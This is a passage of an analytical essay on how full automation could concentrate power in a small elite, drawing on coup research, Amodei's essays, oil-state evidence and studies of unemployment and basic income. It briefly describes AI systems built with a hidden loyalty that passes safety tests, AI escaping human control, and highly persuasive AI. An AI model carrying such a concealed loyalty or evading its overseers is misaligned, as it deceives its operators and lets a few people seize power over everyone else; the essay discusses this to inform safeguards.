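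A comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, by someone who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives two good reasons to doubt this. Biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state run by machines. And if a free population really could do such damage, its rulers would have a strong motive to shrink or confine it, and their best excuse for watching everyone. The commenter also expects AI systems to end up owning most of the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people could. The human owners' advantage would then be temporary, and elite control would give way to machine autonomy.

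### Orders that nobody can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues treat this kind of dependence as one of the main reasons states pay attention to their citizens.

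The more people a ruler needs to carry out an unlawful order, the more likely it generally is to fail. As a rough illustration, suppose that an order requires n people, that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and that a single refusal stops it. The order's chance of success is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% with 100 people, 60% with ten, and 95% with one. Real refusals are less independent, because soldiers watch what their comrades do and rulers promote the loyal ones, and a single refusal is rarely enough to stop an order. But replacing most of the 100 people with obedient machines would make the order much more likely to succeed, even if those who remain are as likely to refuse as before.

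Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- Heads of government or military commanders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- People who build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that passes safety tests, and an army or ministry could then adopt the systems without knowing about it.
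- A few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking.

A leader who replaces his staff with machines to save money or keep up with a rival country may find years later that nobody is left who could refuse him, even if he never planned a coup. Voters and judges can at least see this happening. Machines built with a secret loyalty are harder to guard against because only a few engineers might be involved, and the danger depends largely on whether outside experts can find the loyalty. Exclusive access to the most capable machines gives an advantage only while the lead lasts, but someone could use a short lead to gain lasting power.

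Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against such misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced capabilities with several independent parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies supply an army's AI, someone who plants a secret loyalty in one company's systems does not gain control of the whole army.

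These safeguards spread the power to refuse orders among more people, or build refusal into the machines. They could work under full automation, because an AI system that rejects unlawful orders does what a conscientious officer used to do. Their weakness is that somebody has to be able to change the systems' instructions, and a head of state who can do that alone can remove the refusal.

### A warning from the head of an AI company

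Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described similar dangers from the technology his company is building. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is about AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be only a year or two away, though he stresses that AI may advance more slowly and that some or all of the risks may never materialise.

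A government or company that controlled such a "country" could use it to seize or keep power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei mainly demands that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He fears tools such as autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and propaganda, and he thinks democracies should rule out using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also wants new civil-liberties laws.

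He worries most about authoritarian states, especially China, which combines advanced AI with an existing system of surveillance. In passages published by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also warns about "AI companies themselves", which he admits is awkward for someone in his position. These companies own large data centres, know better than anyone how to use the most advanced models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that they could use their products to brainwash their customers. According to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer in February 2026 that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had become concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

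In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that an automated drone army could obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to question. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and require those used abroad to respond to courts and legislators, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. He would also stop government agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk and give anyone facing legal action by the government the right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary firms do, and gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

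Amodei's position makes him better informed but less impartial. He admits something his industry would rather people didn't dwell on, but a reputation for candour is also good for business. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises him more sharply, for treating the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

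Some of his remedies would themselves keep AI in fewer hands. He wants democracies to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, which would strengthen the governments and companies in the coalition, including Anthropic. That may be worth doing if the alternative is a more powerful dictatorship, but it makes checks within the coalition more important.

### Watching and persuading

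Kaczynski predicted that "improved techniques" would give the elite greater control over the masses. In paragraphs 152 and 153, he describes control over behaviour spreading through small steps rather than a grand design by rulers. Each step looks like a sensible response to a problem such as crime or alcoholism.

Facial recognition in China is the best-studied recent case. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought markedly more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

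It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because places that expect unrest buy more cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes protest more likely regardless of what the police have bought. This weather led to less unrest in places with a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. Companies that won public-security contracts also produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, so spending on political repression helped pay for further progress in AI.

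These results are good evidence that AI can help an existing government keep control. The evidence on unrest comes from reported incidents, so it may miss protests that censors suppressed, and places that buy a lot of cameras may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't account for. Police officers also still had to act on what the cameras recorded. The study shows how an elite could keep power with less public consent, but it doesn't show AI making an elite smaller, because China's rulers were already few before they had facial recognition.

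Persuasion could reduce an elite's need for force. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are particularly informative because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds when they haven't, but donating costs them money.

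An earlier paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), covers the influence of a model's developers. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

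Neither paper shows that a small group could control public opinion. People in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, but voters can end the conversation, and rival campaigns could use the same systems to argue against each other. Persuasion would help an elite much more if a few companies ran the assistants that everyone consults, as Amodei fears, and trained them all to lean the same way. Citizens might then still vote freely, but form their opinions by talking to machines whose owners they are supposed to judge.

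### Rivals and open models

For now, nobody is close to controlling all advanced AI systems, because several competing American and Chinese companies build them. Rivalry would still limit any one group's power under full automation, since a rival with its own robots needs no popular support to resist. But it would protect everyone else much less. If five companies and two governments share control, each may prevent the others from ruling the world while none of them needs the public. Kaczynski allows for this in paragraph 163, where he says the system may be a single organisation or several that both cooperate and compete. He expects only a small number of people to have real power in either case.

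Rivals for power once had reasons to win over ordinary people, because they competed for soldiers, taxpayers and good workers. Under full automation, they would compete for chips, energy and land instead.

Openly released models make it harder for a small elite to keep AI to itself. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. A three-month lag leaves two sides much closer than a three-year lag between countries, which Amodei compares to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

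Open models may not stay so close behind the leading ones. The companies that release them could stop, or governments could forbid their release for fear that terrorists would use them. Progress might also speed up once AI does most AI research, so that a three-month lag would mean a much larger difference in ability.

Even if open models didn't lag behind closed ones, they wouldn't give people equal power, because people need computers to run them. Someone with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies. Under full automation, open models would help people who own hardware or can afford to rent it, so they would limit the power of the largest companies over smaller ones and of rich countries over middling ones. A person with no income and an old laptop could get good advice from an open model but couldn't use it to raise an army.

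### What institutions can still do

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy's essay within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accuse him of tunnel vision because he looks at technology and leaves out the society around it. Governments, courts, social movements and markets shape technologies as much as technologies shape them.

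Their main example is nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts promised a small reactor in every home, and pessimists expected the end of the world. Neither happened. Protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties greatly slowed the technology. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their reply, adds that experts were still predicting in 1974 that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them, farmers uprooted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

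Part of their argument is now out of date. They thought the inability to learn in any significant way would hold robots back for a long time. They wrote that artificial life would be more a metaphor for society than a threat to it until it managed such things as entering a debate, joining a union or engineering a cartel, but AI systems can now out-argue debate champions.

Their argument about institutions doesn't depend on that prediction, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks a technology's effects follow from its design. But it is a much better reply to Joy than to paragraph 174. Joy feared that dangerous technology would reach too many people. The institutions that kept reactors out of people's homes left them to governments and large companies, so in that case restricting a dangerous technology also concentrated control over it.

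Many of the forces that Brown and Duguid describe also rely on leverage that full automation would remove. Strikes and boycotts, including the boycott of genetically modified food, would hurt nobody powerful once most people had no work or wages to withhold. People could still gather in the streets, but the government could identify them with cameras and disperse them with machines instead of police or soldiers who might hesitate. Protest would have to work by shaming or dividing the rulers, as it sometimes does.

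Regulators, treaties, courts and elections don't depend on anyone's labour in the same direct way. An election decides who holds office because officials and soldiers obey the winner, and a court's judgment matters because people carry it out. If machines take over this work, elections and courts can still function, provided the machines obey the election's winner and the courts even when the current president orders otherwise. Trammell and Patel's taxes, Amodei's judicial off switch and the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* all require machines that obey in this way, as would any scheme for shared ownership.

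Legislators can write such rules into the machines before handing the army, the police and the civil service over to them. Doing so afterwards would be much harder if the person in charge objected, because the soldiers and officials who might have sided with the legislators would already be gone.

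## What could happen to people whose labour is not needed

Ordinary people have leverage over governments that need their work, taxes and military service. In paragraph 174, Kaczynski expects full automation to make most people "a useless burden on the system", so that a ruthless elite might kill them and a humane one might let them die out. Whether he is right depends largely on why the powerful look after people now. He has a strong case if they do so only because they need them, but if they also have other reasons, some of those might still apply after full automation.

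### Why elites conceded the vote

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who governed much of Western Europe gave poorer men the vote, although many of them expected the poor to use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that these rulers were trying to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first such reform in 1831, told Parliament that nobody was more decidedly against universal suffrage than he was, but he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

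Paying off the poor would have cost the elite less than sharing power, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would last, because an elite pays while it is afraid and stops when the danger has passed. Once the poor have the vote, they can set the taxes themselves.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when payments are enough to prevent a revolution. A poor family earns 10 a year and could expect 14 a year after a revolution. The elite can afford to pay it an extra 10 a year, but does so only in years when revolution is a real danger. If that danger arises one year in ten, the payments average 1 a year, so the family can expect only 11 a year and does better by revolting while it has the chance. If the danger arises every second year, the payments average 5, so the family can expect 15 and does better by not revolting. With the vote, it would get the extra 10 every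 year.

This means that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win power, because it threatens the rulers so often that their promises to it are believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck's government created a welfare state while parliament still had no power to appoint ministers.

In Britain, riots preceded the voting reforms of 1832 and 1867, and redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the elite extended the vote because they had come to believe in equality, since the writings of Rousseau and Paine had circulated across Europe for decades before Sweden and Germany became democratic. They also doubt that politicians were mainly seeking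 new supporters, as the Conservatives extended the vote in 1867 and lost the next election.

Their case is persuasive for these countries, though it relies on historians' judgements about what politicians feared. The vote may also have helped the poor less than they imply. Later research by Acemoglu, Naidu, Robinson and others found that democracy does not consistently reduce after-tax inequality.

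In this account, people's leverage comes from the threat of revolt, and they could still threaten revolt if they had no jobs. They would have more to gain from it, since the owners of the machines would have nearly everything. Full automation would therefore remove this kind of leverage only if surveillance and automated weapons made revolt hopeless.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume, for simplicity, that an elite can't take the vote back once it has given it, though they know this is not always true. Their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. The vote protects people as long as the elite would lose more by taking it away than it would gain.

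### What a selfish elite would concede

People can have leverage over an elite as workers and as possible rebels. As a simple rule, the most a purely self-interested elite would concede in a year is the output it would lose if people stopped working, plus the chance of a revolt multiplied by what the elite would lose in one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Before full automation | After full automation |
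|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Output lost if people stop working | 60 | 0 |
| Chance of a revolt | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of a revolt | 50 | 500 |
| Most the elite would concede | 60 + 10 = 70 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The economy is ten times as large, but people can get at most a seventh of what they could get before. The threat of revolt is still worth 10, because revolts have become ten times as costly but a tenth as likely. The whole loss therefore comes from nobody needing people's work.

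If the chance of a revolt had stayed at 20%, the elite would concede up to 100, more than before. People who could still threaten to revolt might therefore do well under full automation, even with no labour to withhold.

A little goodwill also makes a large difference. Suppose the elite would willingly give away 6% of output, regardless of what people could threaten to do. After full automation this comes to 60, which brings the people's total back to 70. The same 6% would have been worth only 6 in the old economy. The elite would hardly notice the expense, since it would keep 930 instead of the 30 it had before.

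The rule sets only an upper limit, and people often get much less. American slave owners depended entirely on the labour of slaves, but they used violence to stop slaves from withholding it. Because the owners needed this labour, they had a reason to keep slaves alive but no reason to free them.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies will stop investing in people once their revenue comes from AI. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can help or threaten those in power. For example, a government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago quotes Laine's summary that labour-replacing AI "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans".

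The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, partly because their governments can fund themselves without taxing people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it won't run out as oil does and can replace soldiers and officials.

They apply the argument to jobs that people might want to reserve for humans. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but that preference won't keep teachers employed if parents have no income and the state gains nothing by paying for schools.

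Drago and Laine's argument has the advantage that people can watch for early signs of the curse. They say that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to provide a share similar to oil's in other countries, those governments would depend much less on their citizens' earnings, though that alone would not show that they had begun to neglect anyone.

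In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar danger, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he treats it as an unlikely extreme. He also thinks AI could bring great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had. Drago and Laine, by contrast, treat neglect as the default outcome.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to run a whole economy would escape human control and get rid of everyone, so worrying about jobs was pointless. This is a reason to doubt that an elite would keep control, but it leaves open what an elite would do if it did. The commenter also doubted the standard account of the resource curse.

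### Evidence from oil states

That doubt has some support. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries' records back to 1800 and disputed the view that oil keeps countries undemocratic. Critics who reanalysed the same data replied that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period up to the 1970s. Governments in poorer countries then took over oil profits that had gone to foreign companies, and the critics found that from about 1980 oil made a transition to democracy less likely. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and AI profits would be less dangerous if they went to many shareholders than if they went to a ruler.

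Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out a different problem with research on how oil affects health and education. Most studies compare oil states with other countries that have the same income per person. But oil raises a country's measured income long before the country can use the money to train more doctors and teachers, so these studies compare newly rich oil states with countries that became rich because their people were skilled. A few studies avoid this mistake and find that oil and minerals improve health and education on average.

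Countries also vary widely around the average. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been very poor in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money.

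Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what the rulers had to fear. After oil was discovered in Oman in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to spend the revenue on his subjects. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because "you educated the people". By 1970, a Marxist rebellion in the south was gaining ground and a second movement had begun attacks in the rest of the country. The sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him that July with British help and began building schools and clinics within days. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973.

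Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which defeated the southern rebels by 1976. Oil let him pay for both soldiers and schools, whereas a poor government often has to choose between them.

Eibl and Hertog tested whether this happened elsewhere by comparing countries around the world before and after mass movements threatened their governments. In oil states where a movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. They found no consistent improvement where rebels wanted to break away or where the country had no oil. British advisers and a family quarrel make Oman an unusual case, but the wider comparison supports the idea that rich rulers become generous when they fear losing power.

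This fits the rule about concessions and is bad news for people under full automation. If cameras and armed drones made rebellion hopeless, a ruler like Said would never need to provide welfare as Qaboos did. Welfare might continue for a while where it already existed, since Eibl and Hertog note that cutting it gives opponents something to rally around, but that would matter to a ruler only if the opponents were dangerous.

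A small concession may even be worse for the elite than none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. Payments directly to people were the most effective at preventing it. An elite might therefore share generously or rely on repression alone, rather than make the modest payment that the rule allows.

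Norway is the most hopeful case. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government saved this money for the public without a rebellion forcing it to. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in 1969, and its voters could remove anyone who tried to keep the proceeds. The United States and Europe resemble Norway at that time much more than they resemble Oman, so AI profits are less likely to automatically lead their governments to neglect the public. However, Norway's government depended on human officials and soldiers.

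The Gulf monarchies also suggest that being needed does not always protect people. The foreigners who do most of the work there have far fewer rights than the citizens and get little of the oil money. The economy needs foreign workers but no particular one of them, because employers can send home anyone who complains and hire a replacement. The economy needs citizens much less, but the rulers cannot easily send them away.

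### Extermination and falling births

An elite that wanted to save money would have little reason to kill anyone after full automation. In the illustration, keeping people at their old standard of living costs 70 out of an output of 1,000. If output grew tenfold again, it would cost 70 out of 10,000. The masses, whom Kaczynski calls a burden, would therefore take a smaller share of output as the elite grew richer.

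The elite might harm people whose labour it did not need for reasons other than the cost of supporting them. People take up land and use energy, which could remain scarce however rich the elite became. The elite might also fear them, or despise them because of an ideology. Genocides have generally had more to do with hatred, fear and competition for land than with the cost of feeding the victims, and full automation would not remove those motives.

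Fear is the most troubling motive because the rule about concessions doesn't protect people from it. An elite that pays 10 a year to avoid revolt will have paid 500 after 50 years. Suppose trying to kill everyone carried a 10% chance of provoking a revolt that cost 500. The expected loss would be 50, and the payments would end. With these numbers, a perfectly selfish elite that thought ahead would try to kill everyone. People's leverage can give such an elite a reason to pay them for now, but their survival also depends on the elite having some goodwill or on somebody being able to stop it.

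Members of an elite would also differ in generosity. If a hundred people each owned a hundredth of the machines, seven of them could support everyone at the old standard of living by giving up all they had, or all hundred could do it by giving up 7% each. The elite therefore wouldn't have to be unanimous for everyone to be supported. But one ruthless member with his own army could start killing people, and the others' generosity would then help only if they were prepared to fight him.

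Kaczynski's humane elite might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until everyone else died out, but this would take centuries. If every couple had one child and a generation took 30 years, the world's eight billion people would still have about eight million descendants after three centuries. An elite willing to support people for that long could hardly claim that it lacked the resources to keep them.

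Persuasion would also become less effective over time. In a population of 1,000, 990 people might have one child per couple, while the other 10 belong to a religious community that has four per couple. If children follow their parents' habits, the total falls to about 200 after three generations. It then begins to rise, because by the fourth generation most people belong to the community that ignored the propaganda. To keep the population falling, the elite would have to sterilise people against their will, and it would no longer be humane.

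A less complete version, in which the population shrinks through low birth rates, is more plausible. Birth rates have already fallen below replacement in most rich countries without any elite planning it, and governments now worry about this because they need workers and taxpayers. China limited most couples to one child from 1980, but allowed two from 2016 and three from 2021 as its population aged. Under full automation, a government would lose this reason to encourage births. It could let the population shrink by doing nothing, and people who wanted more children could still have them.

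### Frase's four futures

The American writer Peter Frase gives a different reason for extermination. In *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin that he expanded into a book in 2016, he supposes that machines have made most human labour unnecessary. He then asks whether resources are abundant or scarce, and whether people are equal or live under a ruling class.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
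|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism | Rentism |
| Scarcity | Socialism | Exterminism |

Under communism, everyone can have what they want. Under socialism, nobody has to work, but a democratic government rations energy and materials. In one version of socialism, everyone receives the same allowance and may trade parts of it.

Under what Frase calls rentism, machines could make nearly anything for anyone, but a small class owns the patents and copyrights and charges for their use. The owners need customers who can pay. Taxing the owners and giving the money to everyone else would keep the system going, but each company would like the others to pay the tax. Frase also asks why the owners would sell anything when their own machines could supply whatever they wanted. One of his answers, quoted in the New Statesman's review of his book, is that for many powerful people "having power over others"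 is a reward in itself. They might keep servants as a sign of rank.

The elite's wish to be served could keep people alive when nobody needs their work, and supporting them would cost the elite very little. But it gives servants little reason to feel safe, because each member of the elite needs only a few dozen of them.

Exterminism, a term Frase takes from the historian E. P. Thompson, follows when resources are scarce and a ruling class has no need for workers. Frase thinks the rich would first try to buy the poor off, but this would encourage the poor to demand more. The rich could instead retreat into guarded enclaves, but they would always fear that the poor might break in. Once nobody needed the poor as workers, the rich might end the danger by killing them.

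Frase's evidence that payments lead to greater demands comes from the welfare states of the later twentieth century, when employers feared losing both profits and control of the workplace. But those demands came from workers who could strike. People without jobs have much less to bargain with, so an elite could probably keep its payments steady. His argument works only if the poor are weak enough for the rich to destroy but still dangerous enough for the rich to fear. Both may be true for a period when automation has spread quickly and automated weapons are good but not yet overwhelming. Before then, killing the poor would be too risky, and afterwards the rich would have less reason to fear them.

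Scarcity is also not certain, since machines that do all the work could build solar plants, recycle metals and perhaps remove carbon from the air. Land would still be limited, as in the earlier island example, but an elite of a few thousand people could not use much of it themselves. Other people would be in their way only if the elite wanted the rest for something else, such as more machines.

Frase presents his futures as simplified types and expects reality to fall between them. In an interview for the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he said that rentism and exterminism had become more real since he wrote his book, and that climate change had moved faster than he anticipated. He also said that political struggle would decide who benefits from automation, and cited the eight-hour day as something trade unions and socialists had won. They won it partly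 by striking, while employers still needed workers.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Many people already live without doing work that the economy needs. Rich countries spend about 8% of their output on public pensions, more than the 6% of goodwill in the illustration. They also support young children and people too disabled to work. This support is the best evidence against Kaczynski, but its strength depends on why countries provide it.

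Votes partly explain why governments pay pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to grow old. Britain introduced government pensions between 1906 and 1914, after the reforms that gave most working men the vote. Bismarck's Germany introduced them earlier to win over workers who could not choose their government but might have overthrown it.

Children can't vote, but their parents can, and the state expects children to become workers and taxpayers. Severely disabled people may have neither advantage, yet most still receive support. However, their relatives often work, vote and serve in the army, which fits Kaczynski's later claim that states support people who do no useful work because abandoning them would anger everyone else.

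A case from Nazi Germany partly supports him. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the regime gassed about 70,000 patients from institutions for disabled and mentally ill people. Its propaganda had taught schoolchildren to calculate what such patients cost the public. Families grew suspicious, and Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from his pulpit. Hitler then ordered the gassing to stop, although doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Historians disagree about how far the protests caused the halt, but the regime was at war and needed the patients' relatives to work and fight.

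Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the extension of the vote to British women mostly to a change in values, because the suffragettes never seriously threatened revolution, although some of them planted bombs. They add that a change in values could be enough because votes for women did not take much money from the rich. Supporting everyone after full automation would also cost the rich a very small share of their wealth, so their values might again be enough to make them do it.

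Foreign aid is a harder test, because the recipients have no votes in the countries that pay and usually no relatives there. In 2024, rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid, and some of that aid served the donors' own interests. If an elite were only this generous, it would give about 3 in the illustration, far short of the 60 that people need. The economy would have to grow another 18-fold before 0.33% of its output met that need. This would take about 18 years at 18% a year, the growth rate that output eventually reaches in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario.

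People could be poor for a generation and then live comfortably on a tiny share of a vast economy, provided that food, land and energy did not become more expensive as the economy grew. How badly they suffered in the meantime would depend on their savings and on whether governments still taxed the owners of the machines.

Full automation would affect these protections differently. People could no longer rely on relatives who work, though a few would have family in the elite. Votes would still count in countries where the machines that run the state obeyed the election winner. Compassion doesn't depend on anyone's usefulness, but an elite that lived apart from everyone else might feel no more for its fellow citizens than taxpayers now feel for strangers abroad.

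Support that depends on the elite's goodwill could also stop at any time, like the payments that Europe's poor had reason to distrust. The elite's grandchildren might feel little for people whose labour nobody had needed in their lifetime. An elite that wanted its support to last could give people votes and build machines that enforced the results even against its own heirs, but it would then give up much of the control that made it an elite.

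## Whether people who are provided for can be free

An elite might support everyone for generations without ever giving them a vote. Paragraph 174 of Kaczynski's manifesto describes a benevolent elite of this kind, the "good shepherds". They meet everyone's physical needs, raise all children under "psychologically hygienic conditions", supply wholesome hobbies, and send anyone who becomes dissatisfied for "treatment". Kaczynski concludes that people would sink to "the status of domestic animals".

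His conclusion combines three claims:

1. Life without necessary work is purposeless.
2. People whose lives are purposeless will be content only if somebody alters their minds or bodies.
3. People whom somebody has altered in this way are not free, however happy they are.

A reader can accept some of these objections without accepting them all. For example, someone who expects to enjoy a life without work might still object to being governed by rulers who look after them.

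### An unemployed village

The textile factory at Marienthal, a village about 20 miles from Vienna, closed in 1929. *Marienthal*, a study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel first published in 1933, describes what the villagers did with their time afterwards. The researchers kept a file on each of the 478 families and collected meal records, life histories and accounts of how people spent their days. They also distributed clothes and provided medical care, partly so that people would talk to them. The research lasted from November 1931 to May 1932, and unemployment affected about three quarters of the families, according to *The Marienthal Study* by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria.

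The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Even the people who still used it read half as many books, 1.6 a year instead of 3.2. The local Social Democrats lost a third of their members, although unemployed members paid almost nothing. Nobody looked after the park, which the villagers had once been proud of. The psychologist Oeser, who summarised the study in 1939, mentions that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch.

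Jahoda and her colleagues distinguished four attitudes among the families. Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work. Resigned families, the most common kind, kept their homes in order and had some happy moments, but had no plans and expected nothing. Some families were in despair, and others were so apathetic that they neglected their homes and children.

Many socialists had expected mass unemployment to cause a revolt. Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. Its director, Lazarsfeld, came from the Austrian socialist movement, so he had little reason to want to find apathy. An elite would find this apathy reassuring, because people who have stopped reading newspapers and attending meetings are unlikely to overthrow it.

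The study seems to support Kaczynski, but the villagers were desperately poor. They lived on about a quarter of normal wages, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Families with more money coped better. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while families in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. Most families in every group had lost their work, so unemployment alone doesn't explain this difference. Money may not fully explain it either, because more capable families may have found more ways to earn.

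The villagers also missed things that have little to do with the power process, Kaczynski's name for setting goals and reaching them through one's own effort. One man who had been a cobbler before he worked in the factory preferred the factory, because a cobbler sits all day with the same two or three people. Yet a cobbler presumably directs more of his own work than a mill hand. The women's experience fits Kaczynski's theory better. Running a household still filled their days, and Jahoda and colleagues concluded that they were unpaid but not really unemployed. But under full automation, machines could do the housework too.

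In her later book *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda argued that besides wages, a job gives people a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a status and a reason to be active. Shepherds could provide most of these without jobs, for example through schools, clubs and sports leagues. They would find it harder to supply a shared purpose, since machines could do anything a group of people set out to do, and do it better.

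### Cash without conditions

People who receive money without working for it do not seem to fall into apathy, at least while they can still get jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month and the rest $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman has long argued that people might need a basic income if AI took over their work.

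The larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one or two hours a week. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

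Time spent is a crude measure of what people gain, though. OpenResearch, the non-profit laboratory behind the trial, later found that parents who received the larger payments reported supervising their children more closely. It also concluded that recipients were better able to make decisions that suited their lives.

The trial is good evidence that a regular income does not make people idle or miserable. But we can learn little from it about life without work, because most participants who had jobs kept them. The US government's Pathways to Work database records that 58% of participants had jobs. Participants also knew that the payments would last only three years, so anyone who gave up work would probably have to find work again.

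### Retirement

Retired people come closer to the shepherds' wards, since many never work again and most have enough to live on. Their experience varies. Because poor health makes some people retire, Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018), in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?*, used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions to isolate the effects of retirement itself. They found that it improved health and life satisfaction.

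*Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2020) studied an Austrian policy that let older workers in certain regions leave work about three years earlier than workers elsewhere. Leaving a year earlier raised men's risk of premature death by 6.8% but had no significant effect for women. In the Netherlands, Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017) found that a temporary offer of early retirement to civil servants lowered men's chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. The Austrian men left through long unemployment benefits, often in regions where industry was declining, while the Dutch men took up a pension offer. This may partly explain the different results, because unemployed and retired people have very different standing.

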